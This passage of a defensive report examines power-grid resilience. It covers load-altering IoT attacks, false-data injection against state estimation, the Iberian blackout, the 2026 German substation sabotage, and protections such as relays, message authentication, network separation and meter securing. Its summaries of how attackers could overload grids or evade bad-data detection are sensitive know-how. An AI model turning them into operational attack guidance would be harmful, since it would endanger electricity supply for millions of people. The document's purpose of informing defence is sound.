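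The western part had been importing power from the east, and its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 Hz. Automatic equipment disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand, which left more than 15 million households without power. Operators rejoined the three parts after 38 minutes, and supply was back to normal in under two hours. The relays had helped spread the failure from line to line, and load shedding then stopped it. Even when load shedding works perfectly, some customers lose power.

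### Reserves and mechanical limits

Fast reserves also respond to the real frequency. When a line failed in the Czech Republic in July 2025, four generating units at two sites used their own measurements to detect a frequency deviation of more than 0.2 Hz. Within five seconds they had switched to a mode in which output follows frequency, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025). But one unit had a boiler failure 38 seconds after the line went out and began to lose power, so a correct local response can still fail if the machine can't sustain it.

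Batteries now provide part of this response. When Britain's link to Norway failed, cutting off 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of supply, batteries under contract for frequency services delivered over 450 MW, about a third of the loss. Energy-Storage.news' *UK loses 1.4GW of power in interconnector trip* attributes that figure to a manager at Kraken, a company that operates some of the batteries. A battery can sense frequency at its own site, but companies like Kraken run many batteries through one software platform. A battery may therefore respond locally while the company decides remotely which batteries stand ready.

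Mechanical limits work without a network or a computer. Many steam turbines have a device that shuts off the steam if the shaft spins too fast, and in older designs the rotation throws a spring-loaded bolt outward to trigger it. Safety valves on boilers open when the pressure gets too high. Large thermal plants also take minutes to change their output substantially, whatever command a controller sends. These limits protect the machine rather than the customer, because a turbine that stops safely still leaves the grid with one fewer generator.

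### Manipulated demand as a test

A load-altering attack switches a large number of appliances at once. Unlike a false reading at the control centre, it would change the frequency and line flows that relays respond to. Research on these attacks is therefore a good test of the physical protections, but its results conflict.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) gave the first warning, simulating five variations of the attack on models of real grids. The attack could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. It could also raise the grid's operating costs, to the benefit of a few utilities.

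Mittal later told Route Fifty, a US news outlet for state and local government, that an attacker with 600,000 high-power devices could shift about 3,000 MW in an instant. That is 5 kilowatts per device, so the estimate assumes that every device is large and that the attacker can switch all of them at will. The Princeton researchers also argued that the attacker would not need to know the grid's layout. In their account, an abrupt change in demand makes generators disconnect automatically, and a large blackout follows within seconds.

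Load shedding is meant to interrupt that sequence. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, built a detailed model of how one outage leads to another and applied it to a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. They assumed that the attacker already fully controlled part of the demand, then simulated several types of attack and followed the effects on lines and frequency. With the grid's protections in the model, widespread collapse was unlikely.

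The two studies used different grids and models, and the detailed treatment of protections probably explains much of their disagreement. The 2019 result deserves more weight for a large, well-protected grid. It is less reassuring for a small or isolated one, where the same number of appliances makes up a larger share of demand. It also predates much of the recent growth in solar power and batteries, which has reduced inertia on many grids.

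### What better information changed

Cárdenas then challenged this result with Shekari and Beyah in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), which modeled an attacker who knew more about the grid and its condition. The earlier attackers had switched devices everywhere at random times, while the new one used its knowledge to choose when and where to act. In a small simulated test grid, this attacker could defeat load shedding that was spread evenly across the network, but the grid recovered when it shed load near the disturbance instead.

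The difference between frequency and voltage plausibly explains this. A shortage of power lowers frequency across the whole grid, so disconnecting customers anywhere helps. A voltage problem is local, and disconnecting customers at the other end of the network does little for it. Load shedding that responds only to frequency may not cut demand in the right place to relieve a voltage problem.

The 2019 and 2022 results differed because of what the attacker knew, and the attacker did not have to learn anything by trial and error. Learning could matter indirectly if it let an attacker infer the grid's condition from data it could observe. Studies of learning attackers suggest that this is possible on small networks, but all of them gave the attacker the readings. A utility can make such inference harder by restricting who sees live data on the state of its grid. It can also change where load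 shedding acts without waiting to find out whether attackers can learn to do this.

### Running the grid with more room

*Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (2020), also by Princeton researchers, describes two ways to prepare for an attack that suddenly changes demand, both meant to protect lines from overloads. The first is to set each generator's output in advance so that no line overloads immediately after any attack up to a certain size. The second allows brief overloads, since a line can carry too much power for a short time before it gets too hot. The operator checks beforehand that, after any such attack, it could change the generators' output quickly enough to clear the overload.

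The researchers combine these into one measure. A grid is "α D-robust" if the operator can prevent or clear all line overloads after any attack that raises or lowers demand at each place by at most a fraction α. For example, an α of 0.09 covers any combination of changes of up to 9 percent. Finding the largest α exactly is hard, but the researchers can calculate upper and lower limits for it in a practical amount of time.

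This is the same idea as the N-1 rule, but for a sudden change in demand instead of a lost component. It costs money because the cheapest combination of power plants often leaves some lines nearly full. Route Fifty reports that protecting against a 9 percent increase in demand might raise costs by about 6 percent on a standard 39-node test network modelled on New England.

Nine percent of Spain's demand just before the 2025 blackout would be about 2,300 MW, or about 460,000 devices of the size Mittal assumed. A grid operator would pay the extra 6 percent during normal operation, whether or not anyone attacked. In 2019 an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely, though more plausible as more high-power devices go online. At that level of risk, few operators would want to pay this all year, but they could use the safer settings only during periods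 of particular concern. The method also protects only against overloaded lines, not against frequency or voltage problems.

### Germany, 1 September 2026

Two events in Germany on 1 September 2026 show how these protections behave under stress. Attackers caused two short circuits near a substation in Brandenburg, in the east, and one power plant unit there went offline automatically. Later that day, five lignite-fired units belonging to the power company RWE went offline in the Rhineland after an incident near a substation in Rommerskirchen. The state interior minister said unknown people had deliberately caused a short circuit on an overhead line, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Two sabotage attacks shake Germany's power grid* (2026).

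No customers lost power in either incident. *Ausfall von Kraftwerkszuleitungen im Rheinland* (2026), a statement by the western grid's operator, Amprion, says that the system remained stable throughout and that outside interference was highly likely. Investigators were considering both a foreign state and left-wing extremists as possible perpetrators.

RWE (2026) says the five lost units were feeding about 3,000 MW into the grid. Headlines gave the loss as 4,200 MW, which was the units' capacity. EU rules size the fastest reserves in continental Europe for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so this loss was about as large as the one the grid is built to absorb. If the units had been at full output, the loss would have been 40 percent larger.

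RWE puts the incident at about 8 p.m. and Amprion also places it in the evening, but a police spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *German Power Grid Under Fresh Sabotage Attack, Police Say* (2026) gave the time as 4 p.m. The evening is more likely because the companies were better placed to know when the units stopped. It is unclear from the statements whether all five units stopped at the same moment, which would have been a much harder test for the grid than losing them over several minutes.

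Neither Amprion nor RWE published a frequency figure. Load shedding in continental Europe starts at about 49 Hz, and since nobody lost power, the frequency presumably stayed above that. This is a very loose limit, since in January 2019 nearly all of the fastest reserves were in use when the frequency was only 0.19 Hz below normal. A published frequency record would show how much margin was left in September.

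Herbert Saurugg, president of the Austrian Society for Crisis Preparedness, said in The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026) that even a 3,000 MW outage had been manageable, but that there was no guarantee the same would be true in a different situation. Christian Rehtanz, who heads the energy systems institute at TU Dortmund, distinguished between disconnected equipment, which operators can quickly reconnect, and destroyed equipment, which takes far longer to repair.

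RWE expected to bring two of the Rhineland units back the next morning, a third later that day and the last two by the weekend. Three were running by 3 September, and Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Vollbetrieb erst kommende Woche nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk in Bergheim* (2026) reported that full operation would not resume until the following week. In the meantime, the grid was more exposed to a further loss, although customers noticed nothing.

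### Iberia, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal shows the same kinds of protection failing, though it was not a cyberattack. After the investigators' first report in October 2025, The Sun Malaysia reported that Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the findings pointed to one.

The Iberian grid met the N-1 rule on the morning of its collapse, according to a summary of ENTSO-E's final report in the engineering publication Digital Substation. This is an important limit on the reassuring results for the N-1 rule in simulations of false data, which covered overloaded lines. The collapse instead started with lines that carried too little power, which pushed the voltage up. Most of the solar and wind farms could not adjust to bring it down, because their reactive power stayed in a fixed ratio to their output.

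Relays disconnect generators when voltage gets too high, to protect the equipment. In Spain, the normal operating range for the 400-kilovolt network went up to 435 kilovolts, but generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The Spanish grid could therefore be within its permitted range with almost no margin before generators disconnected. In Portugal, the upper limit was 420 kilovolts.

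Many relay settings were also wrong. At least ten disconnections violated requirements, according to Digital Substation, and some generators disconnected instantly because of a voltage measured away from their grid connection. Each disconnection raised the voltage further.

According to the part of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal value for only 16 seconds. This overvoltage brought down two countries' grids, although it was too short to count as a voltage violation under the European scale for classifying incidents, which requires more than 30 seconds.

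Solar installations below 1 MW, many of them on rooftops, made things worse by disconnecting in large numbers during the critical seconds. The local distribution companies could not monitor them in real time. The devices had similar settings and reacted to the same voltage, so they disconnected together without anyone coordinating them. The effect resembled the attack in *BlackIoT*, in which many small devices act together.

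### Why load shedding could not help

As the frequency fell, load-shedding relays disconnected pumps and then ordinary customers, as their settings required. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's transmission operator, said that the defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. It had an interest in that conclusion because its own conduct was under examination. But the European panel, led by people from operators that the blackout had not affected, reached the same conclusion.

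The problem was that load shedding responds to frequency, which began to fall on the peninsula only at about 12:33:19, after the overvoltage had already removed a large amount of generation. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise voltage, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes motors that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E recommends modernising defence plans to account for fast voltage changes.

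In the simulated attack by Shekari and colleagues, load shedding was spread too evenly to help, and in Iberia it was the wrong response. Both results suggest that frequency-based load shedding protects well against a shortage of power but poorly against problems that begin with voltage.

Although the Iberian grid collapsed, one set of relays did keep the collapse from spreading across the continent that day. According to Power Magazine, the link to Morocco disconnected because of low frequency, and then the alternating-current lines to France disconnected because the Spanish and French grids were no longer in step. A direct-current link to France followed three seconds later. The rest of Europe experienced no significant disturbance, apart from a very short disruption in a small area of south-west France, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

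### Who can change the settings

A relay that measures its own line still depends on the limits programmed into it. Modern relays are small computers, and engineers can often change their settings over a network instead of driving to a remote substation. The settings are therefore the main way remote access could affect local protection. Attackers have also targeted the relays themselves, trying to disable some near Kyiv in 2016 and damaging some in Poland in 2025.

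Utilities can limit remote changes to a relay's settings by requiring someone at the substation to turn a physical switch before the relay accepts them, or by accepting changes only during agreed maintenance periods. They can also send an alarm for every change and regularly compare the settings in use with an approved copy stored elsewhere. Authenticating commands, which means checking who is sending them, adds another barrier.

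The physical switch is the strongest of these measures because an attacker can't turn it by computer, however skilled. But it also slows legitimate changes to settings. The final report on the Iberian blackout calls for correcting protection settings at generators, local networks and small installations, which will take much longer if each correction needs a visit. Manufacturers often update the software of rooftop inverters remotely, and sending a technician to every house instead is hardly practical.

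Comparing settings with an approved copy catches mistakes as well as tampering. Digital Substation recommends that every site check its voltage limits and delays against the current rules. Such a check before April 2025 could have found settings that helped bring down the grid, even if no one suspected an attack.

### Working by hand and starting again

Staff can operate equipment by hand without the control system, which is how the Ukrainian companies restored power within hours in 2015. But manual operation requires keys, vehicles, a way to communicate and trained people near the equipment. It also works only for problems that develop slowly enough for people to respond.

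Manual switching is safe from remote interference but can be too slow, as Spain's shunt reactors showed. Staff had disconnected some of them earlier in the day because the voltage was low during oscillations, and could not reconnect them in time. A reactor can instead switch automatically based on the voltage in its own substation, as a relay does. This is faster than manual switching and doesn't depend on the control centre.

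If everything else fails, operators have to restart the grid, which is called a black start. Most large power stations need electricity from outside to start, so operators begin with a few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants with their own backup supply. They build small areas of working grid around these plants, add customers carefully to keep supply and demand equal, and then connect the areas to one another.

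Portugal had its supply back at 0:22 the next morning, after about 12 hours, and Spain at 4:00, after almost 16. Help from neighbouring grids speeds up recovery. Red Eléctrica called the connection with France crucial, so recovery might have taken longer if France had been in trouble too. The final report recommends better testing of black-start plants. Digital Substation gives the interval as every three years, or after any significant change to the equipment that controls a plant's voltage or protects it.

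A test matters even more if an attacker caused the blackout, because staff would have to restart machines whose controllers they might not trust. At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff recovered by reloading controller programs from backups while the intruder was still active in the network. A restart plan that assumes computers and telephones work properly may not be enough after such an attack.

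### Which protections depend on remote access

How much harm an attacker with remote access can do depends on what the grid's protections measure, who can change their settings, and whether they need a message from elsewhere to act.

| Protection | What it acts on | Does it need the control centre to act? | What remote access could affect | Record in real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical limits | Speed or pressure in the machine | No | Nothing directly | Long use against ordinary faults |
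| Protective relays | Local current, voltage and frequency | No, though some need a link to the far end of the line | Settings, unless a change requires someone on site | Contained the Iberian collapse; some wrong settings fed it |
| Load shedding | Frequency | No | Settings | Stopped the collapse in 2006; could not in 2025 |
| Governors and fast reserves | Frequency at the machine | No, once they are in the right mode | Mode and settings, especially of batteries and inverters | Absorbed a loss of about 3,000 MW in Germany |
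| N-1 rule and safer operating points | Measurements and calculations at the control centre | Yes, to keep up with changing conditions | The measurements and the software | Spain met the N-1 rule and still collapsed |
| Manual operation | Staff at the equipment | No, but staff need instructions | Communications | Worked in Ukraine; too slow in Spain |
| Restart plans | Plants that can start alone | Mostly, to coordinate the areas | Plant controllers and communications | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

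Safety margins offer partial protection. If an operator has left enough spare capacity on the lines, it is still there when an intruder takes over the operator's screens, and no command can make a large thermal plant use it up instantly. But it shrinks as demand changes, and after an hour or two of wrong measurements nobody would know how much was left.

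## What do authentication and network separation stop?

Local relays and mechanical limits resist an intruder because they need no messages from elsewhere. A control centre, however, depends on thousands of readings sent over long distances, and its commands travel back over the same links. Authentication lets the receiver of a message check where it came from, and network separation keeps most computers from reaching the receiver at all.

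### How a receiver checks a message

Suppose a substation reports that line A is carrying 60 MW. The substation and the control centre share a secret key, a long random number that nobody else has. Equipment in the substation uses the key and the reading to calculate a short code, called a message authentication code, and sends it with the reading. The control centre repeats the calculation with the reading it received and its own copy of the key, and accepts the reading if the codes match. If someone along the route has changed 60 to 40, the codes won't match, and the control centre discards the message and can raise an alarm. The same check works for a command to open a breaker.

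Learning does not help an attacker forge such a code. The agents in the simulations improved because some attempts worked better than others, or because recorded readings showed how real readings fit together. An attacker guessing a key gets neither kind of help. A guess that is wrong in one digit produces a code as useless as any other wrong guess, and a year of recorded messages contains no usable pattern. The attacker can only try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion a second would need nearly a billion times the age of the universe to try them all. Bad data detection does not rely on a secret key, so an attacker with enough data can learn which readings pass.

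This argument assumes that the algorithm is sound and the equipment runs it correctly. A flaw in either would weaken the protection, and AI could help someone find one. Grid equipment stays in service for decades, so *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries, recommends protocols whose algorithms the owner can replace later.

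### What a valid code leaves open

A valid code shows that the sender had the key and that nobody changed the message on the way, but the message can still be false. The faulty meter that read 70 MW on a line carrying 60 would send its wrong reading with a valid code, and so would a meter that someone had tampered with. Finding the error still requires comparing the reading with others.

An attacker who controls a device that holds a key can make it sign any message. The risk is greater when several devices share one key, as they do under the current standard for messages inside substations, because an attacker who controls one device can then forge valid messages from the others. Sharing each key among fewer devices and changing keys regularly limit the damage.

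Authenticating the links does not stop an attacker who uses stolen logins to get into the control system. If every link in Ukraine had used authentication in 2015, the breakers would still have received the attackers' commands with valid authentication codes, because the commands came from the companies' own control systems.

Even so, authentication makes the false-data attacks in the simulations much harder to carry out. Islam and colleagues assumed an attacker who already controlled at least a tenth of the sensors on a 300-node network. If messages carry no authentication codes, tapping a few shared communication links might be enough to alter that many readings. If each substation has its own key, the attacker would have to break into each substation whose readings they wanted to alter, and learning does not provide that access. The equipment that checks the codes at the control centre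 then needs the most protection, since it holds a copy of every key.

### A test on substation messages

In newer substations, relays and breakers exchange messages over a local network, including commands to open a breaker. In their standard form, these messages carry no proof of who sent them. Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*, connected two commercial protection devices to a simulated grid and tested four kinds of attack on this traffic. As defenses, they tried authentication codes alone, a check on message order and timing alone, and the two together.

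| Attack | Codes alone | Order and timing check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Old genuine message sent again | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Flood of 1,000 false messages a second | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Genuine messages blocked | Not noticed | Noticed, but not stopped | Noticed, but not stopped |

An old message passes the code check because it was genuine when the sender made it. The current standard therefore also checks message numbers. In the flood, the number check by itself lost track of the numbering and began to reject genuine messages too, so a protection can cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent.

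An authentication code cannot recover a message that never arrives. For that problem, Herath and colleagues suggest a second network path or equipment that reroutes traffic. A code also would not have exposed the frozen readings of January 2019, because no new messages were arriving to check. If a device repeats its reading at fixed intervals and numbers each message, the receiver can tell an unchanged reading from a dead link.

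### The three-millisecond limit

The most urgent protection messages have to arrive within 3 milliseconds, which leaves little time to authenticate them. Part 6 of IEC 62351, a family of international security standards for power-system communication, covers these messages. Its 2007 edition recommended digital signatures, which a sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public one. Checking a signature took several milliseconds, according to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), so the method was too slow to use. The 2020 edition switched to authentication codes, which take far less computing.

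Herath and colleagues found that checking a code on a modest computer, without special tuning, took 0.38 milliseconds on average and 0.64 at worst. Adding the order check raised these figures to 0.54 and 0.88. They put the total added delay, including the time to make the code, below 2 milliseconds. The result is encouraging for new equipment but less informative about relays already in service, which may have weaker processors.

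Digital current and voltage measurements are harder to protect because substation equipment can send them every 0.25 milliseconds. The computer in the test took 0.38 milliseconds per check, so it would fall further behind with every message unless it could check several at once. The 2026 framework reduces the work by calculating only once the part of the code that covers the unchanging portion of each message.

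The time needed to calculate authentication codes is a poor reason to leave readings unprotected between substations and the control centre, because they arrive seconds apart. State estimation and automatic generation control use these readings. Operators in North America and parts of Asia mostly send them over the DNP3 protocol, and most of the rest of the world uses IEC 60870-5-104. Both protocols are more than 20 years old, and *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021) found that neither included authentication in its basic form. DNP3 Secure Authentication adds message authentication codes, and another part of IEC 62351 does the same for IEC 60870-5-104.

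### Why operators leave it off

Most operational technology networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies. "Most" is the agencies' judgement, and it covers factories and waterworks as well as power grids. Some modern equipment includes secure versions of its protocols, but owners often disable them to make systems easier to connect or to keep older devices working.

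In a February 2026 statement quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, CISA said that secure versions of industrial protocols had been available for more than two decades. The agency had interviewed owners and operators in five sectors, including energy, to find out why so few use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes with licence fees on top. Most interviewees found it difficult to issue and renew digital certificates, the electronic documents that tie a key to a device. It also tends to be unclear whether the work belongs to the engineers who run the devices or the security staff who run the certificates.

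In interviews, some operators feared that equipment would reject a critical safety message because a certificate had expired. That fear is reasonable, since losing such a message can do harm even if nobody ever attacks the grid. Such interviews explain why operators hesitate to add authentication, but they can't show what share of grid links still lacks it.

Many operators also assumed that securing a message means encrypting it, which would make faults harder to trace. Signing a message proves its origin and leaves it readable, and CISA advises owners to put signing first. It says constantly updated process readings are often less sensitive and not worth encrypting on devices with little computing power, but it wants data encrypted when it enters or leaves the control network.

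The studies of learning attackers somewhat strengthen the case for encryption, because the attackers in them needed readings to learn from or act on. Encrypting the long-distance links would keep many of those readings from an eavesdropper, though not the grid frequency.

It is cheaper to leave old devices unchanged and add the protection with a gateway at each end of a link. This protects traffic between the gateways, where an outsider is most likely to intercept it, but not beyond them.

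### Keeping networks apart

Electricity companies need the internet for their office computers but not for their control systems. Past attackers have moved from office computers to control systems because companies had not separated the two well enough. The usual remedy is a buffer zone, a small network between the office and control networks that holds the few computers both sides may reach. Office staff read copies of grid data there and never connect to the control network. NCSC also recommends that all connections start from inside the control network, so that it never has to accept one from outside.

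Suppliers are harder to keep out, because they often maintain equipment remotely. Under the same guidance, a supplier logs in to an intermediary computer in the buffer zone, which passes the connection on to the equipment. Staff switch this access on when there is work to do and off afterwards, and the intermediary can record the session. If the company learns that a supplier has been hacked, it can cut off that supplier without affecting the others.

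A one-way link, or data diode, is the strictest form of separation. Its hardware can carry data in only one direction, so, like the physical switch that guards a relay's settings, it can't be reversed with a stolen password or a changed setting. A company can use one to copy measurements from the control network to its offices, and staff could keep it running in an emergency while they disconnected everything else. But a data diode doesn't check whether the data are true. It also can't be the only link between a control centre and a substation, because commands and readings travel in opposite directions.

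A password alone is weak protection once someone has stolen it. NCSC recommends a second proof of identity that a fake website can't capture, such as a physical security key. Many older devices can't ask for one, so CISA advises requiring it on the intermediary computer instead. Operators also need emergency accounts that skip the normal checks, because locking an operator out is dangerous. NCSC wants any attempt to use one of these accounts to set off the highest level of alarm.

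Companies also need to watch traffic inside the control network in case an attacker gets through. Control networks are easier to watch than office networks because the same devices exchange the same kinds of messages every day, so a new connection stands out. Maintenance is the main complication, as happened at the smaller Polish heat plant, where contractors were mistakenly suspected. NCSC advises companies to confirm that maintenance activity is legitimate, and CERT Polska wants them to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

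Network separation holds up less well than a secret key against an attacker that can search, because it depends on many individual rules in firewalls and other equipment, and people have to keep all of them correct for years. CISA notes that someone can bridge a supposedly isolated network and that overly permissive rules can undo the isolation. A language-model agent is well suited to finding such mistakes because it can try many possibilities with little effort. But separation also adds steps to an attack, and each step gives defenders another chance to notice it.

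### Private mobile networks

Many substations and small power plants communicate over the mobile phone system. Their SIM cards connect them to a private network, separate from the internet, that a distribution company manages. In the Polish attacks of December 2025, the attacker used such a network, which is easy to regard as internal, to reach the control network of the smaller heat plant. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used this route.

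One cause was a configuration that let any device on the private network connect to any other. CERT Polska asked several organisations that use such networks and found that the configuration was common in Poland. It believes that similar configurations are widespread in other countries. Authenticated measurements would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker used the network to reach other equipment and did not need to forge a reading.

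In August 2026 CERT Polska recommended that companies treat private mobile networks as untrusted. If a company has no say in how the network is set up and can't check its security, it should trust the network no more than the internet. Whoever runs the network should isolate the devices on it from one another. If two devices have to communicate, the company should first consider what would happen if an attacker took over one of them. The control network should accept only connections on an approved list, and staff should log and monitor those connections. CERT Polska also recommended that companies include private mobile networks in their security tests.

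Isolating the devices is probably the most valuable of these measures, because a single change by the network's manager protects every site on it. A small plant may not be able to insist on this and would then have to rely on its own controls. ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* reports that the US agency wants owners to require suppliers and installers to enforce password changes on the equipment they provide.

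### What the law requires, and when

In the United States, NERC writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them. The standards classify computer systems by the harm that their loss or misuse could cause, and they require less of low-impact systems than of medium- and high-impact ones.

| Rule | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-012-2 | Protection for data travelling between control centres, including keeping it available and recovering lost links | 24 months after FERC's approval in May 2024 |
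| CIP-003-9 | Controls on suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems | 1 April 2026 |
| CIP-003-11 | Authentication of remote users, protection of their login data and detection of malicious traffic at low-impact systems | FERC approval in March 2026; NERC's implementation plan sets the start |
| CIP-015-1 | Monitoring inside control networks | 1 October 2028 for certain control centres, two years later for others |
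| EU Regulation 2024/1366 | Risk assessment, with minimum and advanced security requirements | In force since 13 June 2024 |

Of these, CIP-012 comes closest to requiring utilities to authenticate measurements. Its first version required them to protect monitoring data against disclosure and alteration. The second, which FERC approved in *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-012-2* (2024), adds protection against losing the data. But the standard covers only data sent between control centres. TenneT's frozen values came from a link between substations, and most of the readings that feed a state estimator also start in substations. In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved a new definition of a control centre, and that definition affects which sites such rules cover.

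Monitoring inside the network will take longer. Order No. 907 took effect on 2 September 2025, and the duty to monitor begins with the first calendar quarter at least 36 months later, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved* gives the date as 1 October 2028. FERC approved the standard but found it too narrow. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), the commission gave NERC 12 months to extend monitoring to the systems that control access from outside the protected network, because an attacker who took over one of them could enter the network as an apparently trusted user. No US control centre has to comply with the rule for almost two more years, while AISI has measured the progress of AI models on security tasks in months.

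The European code applies directly in every EU country. It aims for one common way of assessing cyber risks to cross-border electricity flows, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)*, a page by the Austrian transmission operator APG. Much of the work in its first year went into risk assessment methods and provisional documents, so the code's practical effect on control networks is still hard to judge.

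### Small sites

Most of the computer systems under the US standards are rated low-impact. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains that a coordinated attack on many of them could do far more harm than their individual ratings suggest, and that an attacker could use one to get into a more important system. The attackers in Poland did both on a small scale.

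The new standard will apply to 1,673 organisations. FERC estimates that it will cost each of the 406 small ones about $34,000, which is small compared with the upgrade costs that operators described to CISA. Two members of the public objected that utilities would have to detect malicious traffic but would have no firm duty to act on it. One of them also asked for minimum requirements on cryptography and network separation. FERC approved the standard unchanged, noting that low-impact sites already need an incident response plan and that NERC is working on further guidance.

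NERC also sees a gap, and its January 2026 roadmap lists low-impact systems, outside companies that operate equipment for others, and smaller solar, wind and battery plants that have only recently had to register. A NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association said that all of these play a critical role in running the grid but fall outside the rules for medium- and high-impact systems. Georgoulis, writing for the Texas reliability organisation in *CIP Roadmap*, says the grid increasingly depends on them. NERC's roadmap recommends but does not require wider use of multi-factor authentication and better protection for traffic over public networks.

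Security rules cover the smallest sites even less. US reliability law excludes local distribution, where rooftop panels and home batteries connect, and the European code focuses on companies important to cross-border flows. The Iberian blackout showed that the sites with the fewest security duties can affect the whole grid when they act at once, although nobody had attacked them.

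## Do checks on measurements hold against an attacker that adapts?

A reading can carry a valid authentication code and still be false, and many links don't use codes. Control centres must therefore also check whether readings are plausible. The standard test misses false readings that agree with one another, and engineers have proposed many ways to detect them since the 2009 result.

In a fixed test of such a defence, researchers prepare a set of attacks in advance and count how many the defence catches. In an adaptive test, the attacker can adjust to the defence. Fixed tests are easier to pass because the attacks cannot improve, and they are far more common. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers almost always evaluate detectors on clean data, which nobody has altered to fool the detector.

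### Securing enough meters

A utility can secure a set of well-chosen meters so that nobody can alter their readings. If the set is large enough, no false picture of the grid can match all of those readings. This defence does not need testing against an attacker that adapts, because it does not try to recognise attacks.

The small substation from the worked example shows why. 100 MW enters, 60 MW leaves on line A and 40 MW on line B. One meter is on the incoming line, one on line B, and one at each end of line A. Suppose the utility secures the incoming meter and the one at the far end of line A. Those two readings, 100 and 60, determine both flows. An intruder who controls the other two meters could make them report 70 on line A and 30 on line B, which add up to the right total, but the 70 is inconsistent with the secured reading of 60. The sum J is then 60, which exceeds the alarm threshold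 of 9.2.

In general, a utility needs to secure at least as many readings as there are unknown quantities in the estimate, and those readings must together determine every unknown. The 118-node network that Hoque and colleagues simulated has 235 unknowns and 700 readings, so full protection would mean securing at least a third of the readings. Even then, an intruder could shift the estimate slightly, by about as much as the secured meters' ordinary errors allow.

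This reasoning makes no assumption about how the attacker behaves or what it has learned, because even an attacker with a perfect model of the grid cannot change the secured readings. The reasoning does assume that the secured meters cannot be tampered with and that the control centre has the right map of the network. A utility would have to guard the meters as well as the links, and keep spare secured readings for when a meter is out for maintenance.

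Phasor measurement units reduce the number of devices to secure, because each one directly measures the voltage and phase angle at its node. Bi and Zhang (2013) point out in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that an attacker cannot falsify the estimated state of a node that has a secured unit. An unsecured unit doesn't guarantee this, because attackers may be able to alter its readings on the way to the control centre.

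The main obstacle is cost. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), the expense of installing phasor measurement units widely led researchers to study where a limited number would help most. *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity* (2018) addresses a similar problem for measurements in general and cites protection schemes from as early as 2010. Bi and Zhang's methods can also protect only selected nodes. The methods search for a chain of secured meters connecting a node to the grid's reference point, since each meter in the chain fixes the difference between one node and the next.

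Securing only some of the meters still helps. In the simulations by Chu and colleagues, one attack required control of measurements across more than 800 nodes. Each secured meter in such an area adds a reading that the false data would have to match.

### Readings that are too clean

Securing meters takes years, but in the meantime a utility can test the readings it already has more thoroughly. The standard test flags only residuals that are too large, but Liu, Wu and Liu found that machine-generated readings often produce residuals that are too small.

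Real meters are always slightly wrong, so their readings never perfectly fit the estimated state of the grid. The generative programs in the study reproduced the recurring patterns in the recorded readings they learned from, but mostly left out random meter error because it does not recur. This is hard to notice in the raw readings, because changes in demand are much larger than meter errors. State estimation accounts for the changes in demand and leaves only the errors, so it reveals that they are missing.

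On a 14-node network, J was typically about 40 for normal readings, and the standard test raised an alarm above 57. For readings from the three generative programs, J was typically between 2 and 10. On a 118-node network, J was typically 355 for normal readings and 8 to 16 for generated ones. Liu, Wu and Liu therefore added a lower threshold. Their test raises an alarm when J is among the lowest or highest 2.5 percent of values seen in normal operation. It needs no examples of attacks and no new equipment, and it adds less than a millionth of a second to an estimate that takes about 46 milliseconds.

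The new test caught 89 to 93 percent of the generated readings on the small network and 99 percent on the larger one. The standard test caught at most 5 percent, about the same share as it flagged among normal readings. The new test raised false alarms on about 4 percent of normal readings, slightly fewer than the standard test.

The test did worse when meter errors were less regular, for example when errors on different meters rose and fell together, and caught 70 to 88 percent on the small network. The standard test also did worse, raising false alarms on 22 percent of normal readings when errors moved together. Real meters may well behave like this, so a utility would have to set the thresholds for both tests from its own records. The demand figures came from the Texas grid, but everything else in the study was simulated. Liu, Wu and Liu expect the test to help against false data with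 unusually small residuals, but not against every kind of false data.

Liu, Wu and Liu used a fixed test and excluded attackers who adapt to their detector, so the 99 percent figure is not evidence for or against the detector's performance on such attackers.

### Moving target defence

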